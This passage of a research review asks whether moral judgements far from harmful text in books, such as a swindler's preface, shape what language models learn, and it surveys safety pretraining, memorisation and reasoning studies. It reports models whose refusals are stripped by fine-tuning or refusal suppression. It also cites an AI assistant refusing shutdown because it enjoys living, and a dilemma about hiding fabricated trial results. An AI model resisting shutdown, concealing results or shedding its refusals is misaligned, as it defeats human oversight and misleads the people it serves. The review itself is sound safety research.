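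The same tests showed that the method can fail because a frame affects every trait it leads the model to expect, including traits it doesn't name. A prompt for brevity stopped the model from learning brevity but still let it learn playfulness. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well.

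### When the preface is in another window

If a cut separates the memoir's preface from chapter 5, the model trains on the fraud as if it had no prompt. By the formula, it would learn the whole 80 points in the example above, whereas it might learn only 20 with the preface in the window. That would support the separation claim, since the model would learn something different from the same passage depending on where the window begins.

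The invented figures probably exaggerate the effect. An inoculation prompt comes right before a short answer and is often the only sign of what the answer will be like. In chapter 5, the nearby text soon makes the fraud predictable, so losing the preface would matter mainly at the start of the chapter.

In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had an instruction to speak Spanish. When the test prompt had no instruction, the model answered in French, because the examples without an instruction had determined its default behaviour. A model trained on some fraud stories with a warning in the window and many others without one may similarly take its default from the stories without a warning.

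### Requesting a fraud and condemning it

The inoculation prompts described so far request the conduct, or in the teaching example excuse it, whereas the memoir's preface says that nobody should admire the schemes. *Believe It or Not* includes a frame that rejects the text below it, but as false rather than immoral. Experiments that add moral comments to pretraining text are closer to a real preface.

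In Wichers and colleagues' formula, a frame's effect depends on whether it makes the conduct more or less likely in the model's predictions. The memoir's preface mentions schemes that ruined several families, which signals that fraud will follow, so it should work somewhat like a request for fraud. An instruction never to deceive anyone would do the opposite. If it lowered the trait from 10 to 5 before training, and the training text then showed the trait at 90, the model would have 85 points to learn instead of 80, so condemnation could make the model learn the trait more strongly.

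The swindler's warning makes fraud more likely in the following chapters but makes cheerful jokes about it less likely. The formula therefore predicts that the same preface would reduce what the model learns about telling fraud stories in general and increase what it learns about telling them without regret. The preface to *Les Liaisons dangereuses* may be less likely to cause such an increase, because it announces letters by wicked people and so makes Merteuil's pride easier to predict. Nobody appears to have tested this with either kind of preface.

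Two results suggest that a frame's attitude may matter less than the subject it names. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A model fine-tuned on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding either "You love owls" or "You hate owls" to the training examples prevented this increase, but adding "You love birds" did not. The researchers think that the lists make the word "owl" more prominent for the model, whatever the attitude towards it.

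The other result comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), whose inoculation prompts contain an invented token that marks a "quarantine" environment. Test prompts that contained the token brought the bad behaviour back, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If models treat moral frames the same way, a preface that condemns fraud could inoculate a model about as well as one that requests it. But the same model could then also return to the cheerful version when asked for a story that condemns fraud.

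## Experiments that put moral comment beside harmful text

The inoculation experiments attached instructions to short answers during fine-tuning. Other teams have added warnings, tags or moral reflections to harmful web pages used for pretraining. In these experiments the judgement is seldom more than a few hundred tokens from the text it concerns, and often much closer.

Most of the results are attack success rates. An attack succeeds when a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer, so a lower rate means a safer model.

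### Rewriting pages sentence by sentence

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They then had a language model rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3. The model had to give context before any sensitive idea, explain why it was sensitive, and word the text so that each sentence was safe when read alone. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

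If a developer rewrote the swindler's memoir this way, the fraud and its judgement would be almost side by side, and a cut between windows would do little harm. But the rewrite would also remove most of chapter 5, including the jokes and probably some of the steps. If the resulting model were safer, the cause could be the closer judgement or the loss of the original text, and this measure doesn't separate the two.

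The team turned the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. It also turned these dialogues into educational articles with a moral lesson. It then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on increasingly rich data mixtures. After safety training, it fine-tuned them on maths problems, which often weakens a model's refusals.

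| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education articles | 20.0% |
| Adding harm tags | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later row of the results table keeps the additions from the rows above, so the measured effect of each addition may depend on the order in which the team made them.

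The refusals and moral articles are separate documents, so the model can learn from them without having the original harmful page in context. Together they lowered the rate by 13.6 points, compared with 10.2 points for the rewritten pages. This fits the rival claim. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports a strong effect from separate documents, with more text about well-behaved AI systems cutting misalignment scores from 45% to 9% in models with 6.9 billion weights.

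### Tags inside the harmful text

The harm tags leave the wording of a harmful page unchanged. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in the page at a rate of 5% of its length, or about one tag for every 20 tokens. They never put it in safe text. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but attacks succeeded least often at 5%.

A tag every 20 tokens puts a judgement about as close to the harmful text as it can be. But the tag includes no reason and doesn't identify the harmful sentence, which may come before or after the tag.

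The team also used the tag when generating answers. Its method, SafeBeam, considers several possible continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability. This method probably accounts for much of the fall from 20.0% to 8.4%. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Safe Data* that the tags are much less effective without it.

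Attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when tags were introduced only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when tags were used in pretraining. Both models were trained with the tag close to harmful text, but pretraining included it on a far larger and more varied collection of pages.

### When to introduce the judgement

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether it matters how early in training this material is introduced. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model had the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the beginning. Two others started on safe pages only and switched to this mix, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. A fourth trained on safe pages throughout.

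With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After maths fine-tuning, switching after 20% gave the best result. SafeBeam generally worked best when the measures were present from the beginning, although it resisted one type of optimised attack better after a delayed start.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell safe pages from harmful ones using the models' internal activations. It did better when the measures had begun earlier, especially if they included tags. But the models that most clearly distinguished safe from harmful text internally were not always the safest in ordinary use.

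An earlier start also meant more training on the added material, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues note that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, which suggests timing had some effect of its own.

### Reflections added to unchanged pages

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left the harmful pages unchanged and added a short moral comment to each. This is closer to a book that includes its author's remarks. They also tested the effect of moving the comment.

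They began with about 500 million documents, mostly web pages, containing 500 billion tokens. Using Maini and colleagues' classifier, they selected every document that scored 3 or more for harm, plus an equal amount of benign text. They included the benign text so that the model wouldn't associate moral reflection only with harmful material. The selection contained 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total.

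A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote a first-person reflection for each selected document. It followed a constitution, a list of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and human dignity, and cited the articles that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, with a maximum of 128, and added about 0.55% to the training text.

The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point. They made points in the first fifth of a document less likely, because there would be little to comment on that early. The writing model received only the text before the insertion point, so the reflection couldn't cover anything later.

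A special marker preceded every reflection and later opened each of the finished assistant's answers, so that the assistant would take on the values in the reflections. The team calls this link persona binding.

The researchers also blocked the rest of the document from attending to the reflection, so unlike a preface, it couldn't help predict any of the original text. It works more like a condemnation that directly follows a depiction of vice. The model still trains on every token of the harmful page, and it gets extra practice in predicting a judgement from what it has just processed.

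After pretraining, the team fine-tuned all its models on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers that expressed the constitution's values. It then tested them in three ways:

- **Adherence to the constitution.** The model chose among four actions in 678 situations. Only one action fitted the constitution, so guessing would score 25%.
- **AI-risk dilemmas.** The model chose between two actions, at least one of them risky. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them.
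- **Resistance to attack.** The team measured attack success on eight sets of harmful prompts.

### Early and late reflections

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. A model trained with reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7% for adherence, compared with 55.2% for a model trained without them. The model with reflections also chose risky actions in the dilemmas 18.2 percentage points less often.

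The team trained another model on the reflections only in the final stage of pretraining. They repeated the selected documents with reflections added and computed the loss only on the reflections, so the early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens over all of pretraining.

The early model beat the late one by 19 points on the dilemmas and by 14 points on the hardest adherence questions. At the smaller scale of 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the leads were only about 4 and 7 points. But the late model resisted attacks as well as the early one, or slightly better, at both scales.

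This timing effect could matter for books because developers usually lengthen training windows near the end of pretraining. If authors' judgements affect training the way these reflections do, a late long-window stage might not fully make up for the short windows before it. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since even the late model was trained with each reflection in the same window as its document.

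Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% for adherence and the model without reflections scored 49.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lead on the dilemmas grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points during fine-tuning. The lead largely failed to appear when the team fine-tuned on the original answers from its source datasets instead of answers in the style of the reflections.

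The reflections did teach the model something that fine-tuning alone did not. In another test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, so the early model had seen that article only in the reflections beside web pages. It still cited the missing article in its answers at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the model without reflections never did.

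### Moving the reflection to the end

To test placement, Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with every reflection at the end of its document. Compared with random placement, end placement clearly lowered the model's adherence to the constitution, slightly improved its choices in the AI-risk dilemmas, and marginally reduced its resistance to attack.

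The differences are small. At this scale, the model with randomly placed reflections scored 37% for adherence and the model without reflections scored 26%, barely above guessing. The five main versions chose risky actions in 62.7% to 67.0% of the dilemmas, so a slight improvement within that range is weak evidence that reflections work better at the end. The large gains on the dilemmas appeared only with 3 billion weights, and the team didn't repeat the placement test at that size.

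Adherence fell when the reflection moved from a random position to the end of the document, but this may be only weak support for the separation claim because the move changed the distance by surprisingly little. The selected documents average 1,041 tokens. If a harmful sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in a document of that length, a randomly placed reflection is about 335 tokens from it on average, and one at the end is about 520 tokens away. Random placement also has a disadvantage that end placement avoids, since in about 45% of cases the harmful sentence would come after the reflection, which could not cover it.

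Something other than distance may therefore explain much of the result. In a preliminary post, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggested that placing reflections at random makes a model keep track of values throughout a document. If the reflection always comes last, the model needs to do this only at the end. If so, unpredictable placement matters more than closeness. A further experiment could test this by putting every reflection directly after the harmful sentence, or exactly halfway through the document.

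The post made a stronger claim than the later paper, reporting that placing reflections at random "significantly outperforms" placing them at the end of the document on safety tests. In the comments on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, readers asked about error bars and questioned the difference between early and late reflections. The researchers agreed that some of the error bars overlapped and that most models were already near the best possible score. The paper uses harder tests, but its error bars cover only variation between test questions, not between training runs, and a second run with a different random start could give somewhat different results.

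### Voice and content

Other versions at the same scale kept the random placement but changed another feature. One used third-person reflections, and its adherence fell close to the level of the model without reflections, although its resistance to attack was still slightly better.

The third-person comments were just as near to the harmful text, so nearness alone wasn't enough. The first person probably helped because it matched the voice of the assistant's later answers. Most condemnation in books isn't written in that voice. Madame de Volanges is commenting on someone else when she sees the hand of Providence in Merteuil's ruin, and the memoirist writes "I" as a swindler.

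Replacing the reflections with short summaries gave much the same result as the third-person version. Adding well-written text beside a harmful page was therefore not enough either without the moral content. Reflections on only the harmful documents, or only the benign ones, also worked less well than reflections on both.

In another version, the team kept the harmful documents in the context window but excluded their tokens from the loss, so the model trained on the reflections but not on the documents. Adherence again fell close to the level without reflections.

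This result is awkward for developers who hope to teach a model the judgement without the tactic. If the memoir's fraud were used only as context for a comment, the model might learn less from the comment too. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that learning to predict a passage builds the representations a model needs to judge it.

### A safety label after every segment

Li and colleagues used a more regular form of judgement, dividing web pages into segments of up to about 100 words, ending at a sentence break where possible, and adding a label after each one. A small classifier labelled each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the unsafe labels included a category such as violence. The researchers put an end-of-text marker after every unsafe label so that the model would learn to stop there.

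Each label is a judgement of the preceding segment, which is at most about 130 tokens long. The tags in *Safety Pretraining* are even closer together, but Li and colleagues point out that a randomly placed tag can come before the harm it marks, in which case it isn't a judgement of anything the model has already processed.

The main models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned them on answers with the same kind of labels, so the finished assistant checks its answer as it writes. To find out what pretraining contributed, they compared this model with one trained on the labels only in fine-tuning. The model that also had labels in pretraining detected 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the other. It also raised slightly more false alarms, and 94.9% of the answers it labelled unsafe were unsafe, compared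 with 97.8% for the other model.

Attacks also succeeded least often against the models with labels in pretraining, at all four sizes the team tried, from 135 million to 4 billion weights. However, the results of labelling only in fine-tuning improved quickly as the models grew. Larger models may need fewer examples of judgement beside harmful text, and Li and colleagues suggest that labelling only a later part of the pretraining data might be enough. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that the advantage of early reflections grew with model size. The two teams measured different skills, and detecting an unsafe answer is a narrower one than choosing well in a moral dilemma.

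### Harm inferred from safe text

Li and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could define harm exactly. Its texts describe invented links between medical compounds and their effects. A text may start from the compound ("drug B leads to heart failure") or from the effect ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The researchers treat a text as harmful only if it starts from a dangerous effect, because it then tells a reader how to injure someone. A text that starts from the compound could be an ordinary warning about side effects.

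The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on several versions of this world, then measured attack success after manipulating the start of the answer and after fine-tuning the model on harmless material.

| Training text | Manipulated answer | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful texts rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful texts removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

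A model trained without any harmful text could still learn from warnings that drug B causes heart failure and use that fact to answer a harmful question. When the researchers removed every mention of a dangerous effect, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. With the safety labels, accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%.

The rewritten texts are the most relevant to the question of distance because they named the compound and called its effect dangerous in the same short text, putting the fact and its condemnation almost side by side. The model still learned the fact and often revealed it.

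These rewrites came from fixed templates, and the models were tiny. The rewritten web pages in *Safety Pretraining* were much more varied and did lower attack success. But that experiment also changed the pages' content, so the artificial world gives clearer evidence of a warning's effect when the dangerous fact stays in the text.

### Web pages and whole books

None of these experiments involves distances close to those in the novels and memoirs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gave each selected document its own training window of 2,048 tokens and kept at most 1,920 tokens of the document. If it had selected the swindler's memoir, the text would have stopped about 1,100 tokens after the preface, so the reflection could not have concerned the vineyard fraud, which starts 32,000 tokens after the preface.

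A developer could instead divide the memoir into short pieces and add a reflection to each. Chapter 5 would then have several judgements nearby, however far away the author's remorse is. The experiments suggest that this could improve an assistant's conduct. They don't show what a model would have learned from the remorse alone, because none of them compares an added comment with one the author had already written.

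The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* differ from human authors' comments in having one voice, one set of values and one format, repeated 51 million times. A model can learn from that regularity even if each reflection has a small effect. Human authors disagree with one another and are sometimes ironic. Defoe's remark on the necklace theft, for example, blames the child's mother, a judgment no constitution would recommend. But an author's comment can draw on facts that a generated one cannot, such as what became of the dentist's widow.

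Many of the comments added to "harmful" documents were about harmless text. Minder and colleagues used a stronger model to check 975 documents that the classifier had rated as most harmful. The stronger model rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. The classifier typically misjudged safety data sheets, source code and pages with words associated with piracy. These errors may have weakened the effect of commenting on real harm, or the benefit may have come mostly from practice in moral reasoning on pages of every kind.

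### Whether the models still learned the tactics

A safer assistant may contain as much information about fraud as a less safe one. Li and colleagues' method is an especially clear example. It trains the model to detect an unsafe segment and stop, so a model that labels a fraud after 100 words has already generated 100 words of it.

Further training can also undo the protection. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their labelled model on harmful examples, but mixed in a few of its original training examples and prompted it to start with a safety label. Attack success was 7.0% with these two precautions and 79.5% without them. The model could have learned some new tactics from the harmful examples, but dropping the precautions also raised attack success from zero to 20.8% after fine-tuning on harmless material, which contained no such tactics.

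Minder and colleagues obtained similar results. When they altered the finished models to suppress refusals, all of them became vulnerable, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. The models with early reflections still did better than the others on adherence and the dilemmas. The reflections had apparently made a lasting change to the models' choices but hadn't removed the ability to give harmful answers.

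Teams could measure that ability directly by comparing how well models trained with and without nearby comments predict new passages about fraud, and then asking the same models to judge those passages. None of these teams appears to have made that comparison. If the models predicted the passages equally well but judged them differently, the comments would have changed how the models judge the tactics without reducing how well they learned them.

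## What trained models show about distant context

Measurements on finished models cover longer distances than the experiments with added comments, and several of them use real novels.

### How far back text improves predictions

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested a model with 490 million weights and a window of 8,192 tokens. They gave it text from books published before 1919, varied the amount of preceding text, and measured how well it predicted ten tokens near the end. Predictions improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of context, but adding more made almost no difference on average.

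The exceptions were mostly words that the model could copy. Predictions of words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. The model also used earlier chapter headings to predict the next chapter number. When the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" in one novel, 2,300 tokens before the next heading, the loss on the correct numeral in that next heading rose by more than 10.

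Distant text improved predictions most in novels. In fiction and other continuous narratives, predictions improved until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. But the content of the distant text seemed to matter little. Shuffling the words in up to 6,000 tokens of it, or replacing them with unrelated text, left average prediction quality almost unchanged, although rare words became harder to predict. Shuffling the preface to the swindler's memoir, for example, would keep the dentist's name but remove the warning about the scheme.

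That model is old and small, and only the top two of its 22 layers could attend directly to text far back. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) used four newer models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. On web pages, the loss kept falling as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. It also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but on poems it seemed to reach a floor.

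At the study's average of 4.79 characters per token for web pages, 10,000 characters is about 2,100 tokens. The newer study therefore mostly covers distances at which Sun and colleagues also found gains, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. The memoir's preface and the vineyard fraud are 32,000 tokens apart, about 15 times those 2,100 tokens.

About half of the fall in the newer models' uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that they could predict almost perfectly, many of which could be copied names and phrases. The rest of the fall came from a small improvement on other tokens. Neither study separated the effect of a judgement from the effects of names, style and plot, and in theory the judgement contributes very little to the average.

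Scheibner and colleagues also trained one of the four models themselves and tested it at intervals during training. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts took much longer to improve. If the same is true at greater distances, the long-window stage at the end of most training schedules may be too short for a model to learn much from a distant preface.

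### What a model can recite from a book

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 14 models had memorised of 200 books. The researchers took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters until the end of the book.

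The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the chance of the whole passage is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was 0.1% or more, which is very high for an exact sequence of that length. As a check, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

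The results varied greatly between books and between models. The table gives the share of each of two novels that lay in passages with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

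Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but longer prompts recovered more text. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 50-token prompts and nearly 80% from 800-token prompts.

A fifty-token prompt (about 37 words) from the middle of a novel will rarely contain any of the evaluative frame, yet the model can sometimes continue the scene word for word. The model can therefore produce a passage without the judgement in its context, though it may still have learned that judgement. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, including the ending, and a prompt from an early chapter still produces the early chapter. To find out whether a model has also memorised the frame, a tester would have to run the same procedure on the preface and the last chapter.

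Models sometimes memorise a book without the material surrounding it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984*, but not the editor's foreword or the appendix in the Books3 copy, likely because many other copies of the novel don't include them. Models probably memorise an author's own preface more often, because most editions print it.

Cooper and colleagues also used the same model to generate a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book from the first few words, with no more than 3,000 tokens in context at a time. Each stretch of text was enough for the model to retrieve the next. The model tended to predict that the document was over at the ends of chapters, possibly because it had trained on some copies that were split by chapter, so the researchers supplied the next chapter heading.

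Later studies found more memorisation than exact matching had shown. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also counted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens. For one model, this raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues found that two commercial models would reproduce most of a novel when given its opening and a plain request to continue it.

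A description of the plot can also trigger recall. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three leading models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced long passages from books they had not been fine-tuned on, often from a different part of the book than the summary described. Among recited stretches of more than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's and 14.3% of DeepSeek-V3.1's came from elsewhere in the book. These passages tended to resemble the summary in content.

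Models therefore seem to link distant passages of a book when the passages are alike, so they could connect a crime to a later passage that retells it with regret. In the memoir, though, the passage most like the vineyard fraud is probably another fraud, and the visit to the widow may have little in common with either.

A passage can also influence a model that doesn't recite it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how adding one sequence to the training text would change the probability of a given output. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential sequence they found was a scene from an Arthur C. Clarke novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay.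 The sequence contained nothing else from the novel. The method is approximate, and the team searched only a fraction of the training data.

### When the judgement comes second

Remorse at the end of a book comes after the deed, and the order of two linked statements affects what a model learns from them. Grosse and colleagues showed this with the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote possible training sentences and estimated how much each would raise the probability of the answer. Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had a strong influence in many wordings. Sentences with the name first had much less influence, and it came from the name alone, since it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the mention of the presidency.

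In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found the same limit by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Some training sentences gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". After training on these, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, it never succeeded, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. But a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence like this when it is in the prompt.

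Researchers have since explained much of this effect and found ways around it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy that changes only the training data of ordinary left-to-right models.

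Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in. These methods produced correct reversals only if the model had to predict the first item of the pair during training. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact.

If a window holds both the vineyard fraud and the author's later remorse, training teaches the model to predict the remorse from the fraud. The model should therefore do better when a tester describes the scheme and asks how the author came to feel about it than when a tester describes the remorse and asks which scheme caused it. The preface has the opposite effect because its warning comes before the fraud. It trains the model to predict the fraud from the warning, which is little help with a question that describes the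 fraud and asks about the warning.

These experiments used facts that appeared in the training data in only one order. Condemnations of fraud in general appear in both orders, since some news reports open with the conviction and others with the crime. The reversal curse should therefore matter mainly for judgements that appear in a single book.

### Joining facts from separate documents

Even if chapter 5 and the remorse are in different windows, a name could connect them. Suppose the dentist is called Amos Pell. A model could learn from one window that the author sold Pell the vineyard, and from another that the author is ashamed of what he did to Pell. A model that combined these facts would link the scheme to the author's later view of it.

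Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts learned from separate documents. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models knew the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they could reason in writing first. When they had to answer without doing so, their accuracy was no better than chance.

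The models did combine the two facts without written reasoning when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

The Python example is like combining "the vineyard scheme is a fraud" with the familiar fact that fraud is wrong, whereas both facts about Pell are rare. If the analogy holds, it should be much harder for a model to learn that this author regretted the scheme than to condemn it.

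Larger models are better at combining real facts, but still do it unreliably. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, using only questions for which the model knew every individual fact. With written reasoning switched off, three large open models joined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, the models joined two facts every time, even among 16 irrelevant chains of facts.

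Ordinary pretraining seems to develop this ability slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that unaided two-step reasoning about birth years began to appear only in its largest runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the test removed most of the models' advantage over guessing.

More training doesn't always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), Zhang and Chen designed a network that could join facts almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell. Afterward it could still recall both facts, but it failed at the second step.

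Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tried to teach a model to join facts. The model recalled individual facts about invented people 97% of the time but still couldn't join them. Adding training texts that joined facts about some of the people helped it answer new questions about those people, but not about anyone else. Study guides may likewise help a model only with the books they discuss.

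### Sharing a window

Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether models combine information from separate documents more easily when those documents share a training window. They continued pretraining three models on Wikipedia articles, with either one article or two related ones in each sequence. They then trained each model to answer a question by first writing out the articles it needed from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

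| Model | HotpotQA, one article | HotpotQA, two articles | 2Wiki, one article | 2Wiki, two articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.6 | 63.7 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.3 | 66.5 | 77.8 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers blocked attention between the two articles. This result is some of the most direct evidence that a shared context window helps a model combine separate texts, and it supports the part of the separation claim that depends on where a book is cut.

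But the benefit also required changing how the articles were paired in each pass through the data, as the researchers did in the main experiment. When they kept the same pairs in the same order throughout, the smallest model scored 57.0% on HotpotQA, slightly worse than with one article at a time. Its recall of the articles also became less accurate. A book's chapters always have the same neighbours, so putting a whole book in one window may help less than these gains suggest. On the other hand, the models in this study made many passes through a small collection, while a model in ordinary pretraining may process an obscure memoir only once or twice.

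Adding more articles to each sequence eventually made recall less accurate. With ten articles per sequence, the smallest model made errors in writing out almost half of the HotpotQA articles it had correctly named, compared with 11% with two. Prato and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of the articles become entangled. If long windows have a similar effect on books, a model could connect more passages but remember each less exactly.

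Reasoning in writing makes it easier for a model to make connections it would otherwise miss. If it writes "the buyer was Amos Pell" before it answers, the name is in its context and can prompt the second fact. A user who asks for a judgement can often wait for that reasoning, but a model writing the next scene of a fraud story has less reason to stop and recall how an earlier author felt about a similar scheme.

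### Models with a whole novel in the prompt

Many current models can take a whole novel as a prompt, including all of its frame. *Storyline Trees* (2026), which proposes a way to organise novels by scene, plotline and theme, reviews evidence that longer windows alone don't make models reason reliably over long texts. Their answers still depend on where the evidence is, how long the text is, and how many words the question shares with the evidence. A model could therefore miss a distant judgement that shares few words with the question. For example, a question about the vineyard shares its main word with chapter 5, but perhaps not with the scene in which the author visits the widow.

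*Attention Flows* (2026) uses summaries to study which parts of a novel a model draws on. It reports that model-written summaries differ systematically from human ones in style and in how they map onto the novel's concepts. Many models also did poorly at aligning summaries with the novels. A summary could mention every major event and still give little weight to a late change of heart. But a difference from human summaries isn't necessarily an error, and it doesn't show that the model missed the moral.

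Direct tests of a story's moral use much shorter texts. *Social Story Frames* (2025) includes the moral among the inferences readers make from social media stories, and defines it as what many readers of a particular forum would take it to be. For a novel such as *Lolita*, that could be very different from what the author meant. *NarraBench* (2025) notes that general tests of narrative understanding are scarce and that most tests use multiple-choice questions. None of this work appears to test whether models can read a whole novel and identify the moral judgment it conveys about a particular act.

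Such a test would measure how well a model reads its prompt, which is a different skill from remembering what it learned from fragments in training. Detkov and colleagues' models combined facts perfectly when the facts were in the prompt but often failed from memory, and the reversal curse disappears when the prompt contains the sentence. So a model could explain the memoirist's remorse very well with the book in its prompt, even if it had learned nothing about that remorse from training on 30 separate windows.

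Famous novels are hard to test with, because a model may know their morals from reviews and study guides without using the text in its prompt. To measure what a model learned from fragments of a book during training, a tester would need to ask about an obscure book from the training data without including its text in the prompt.
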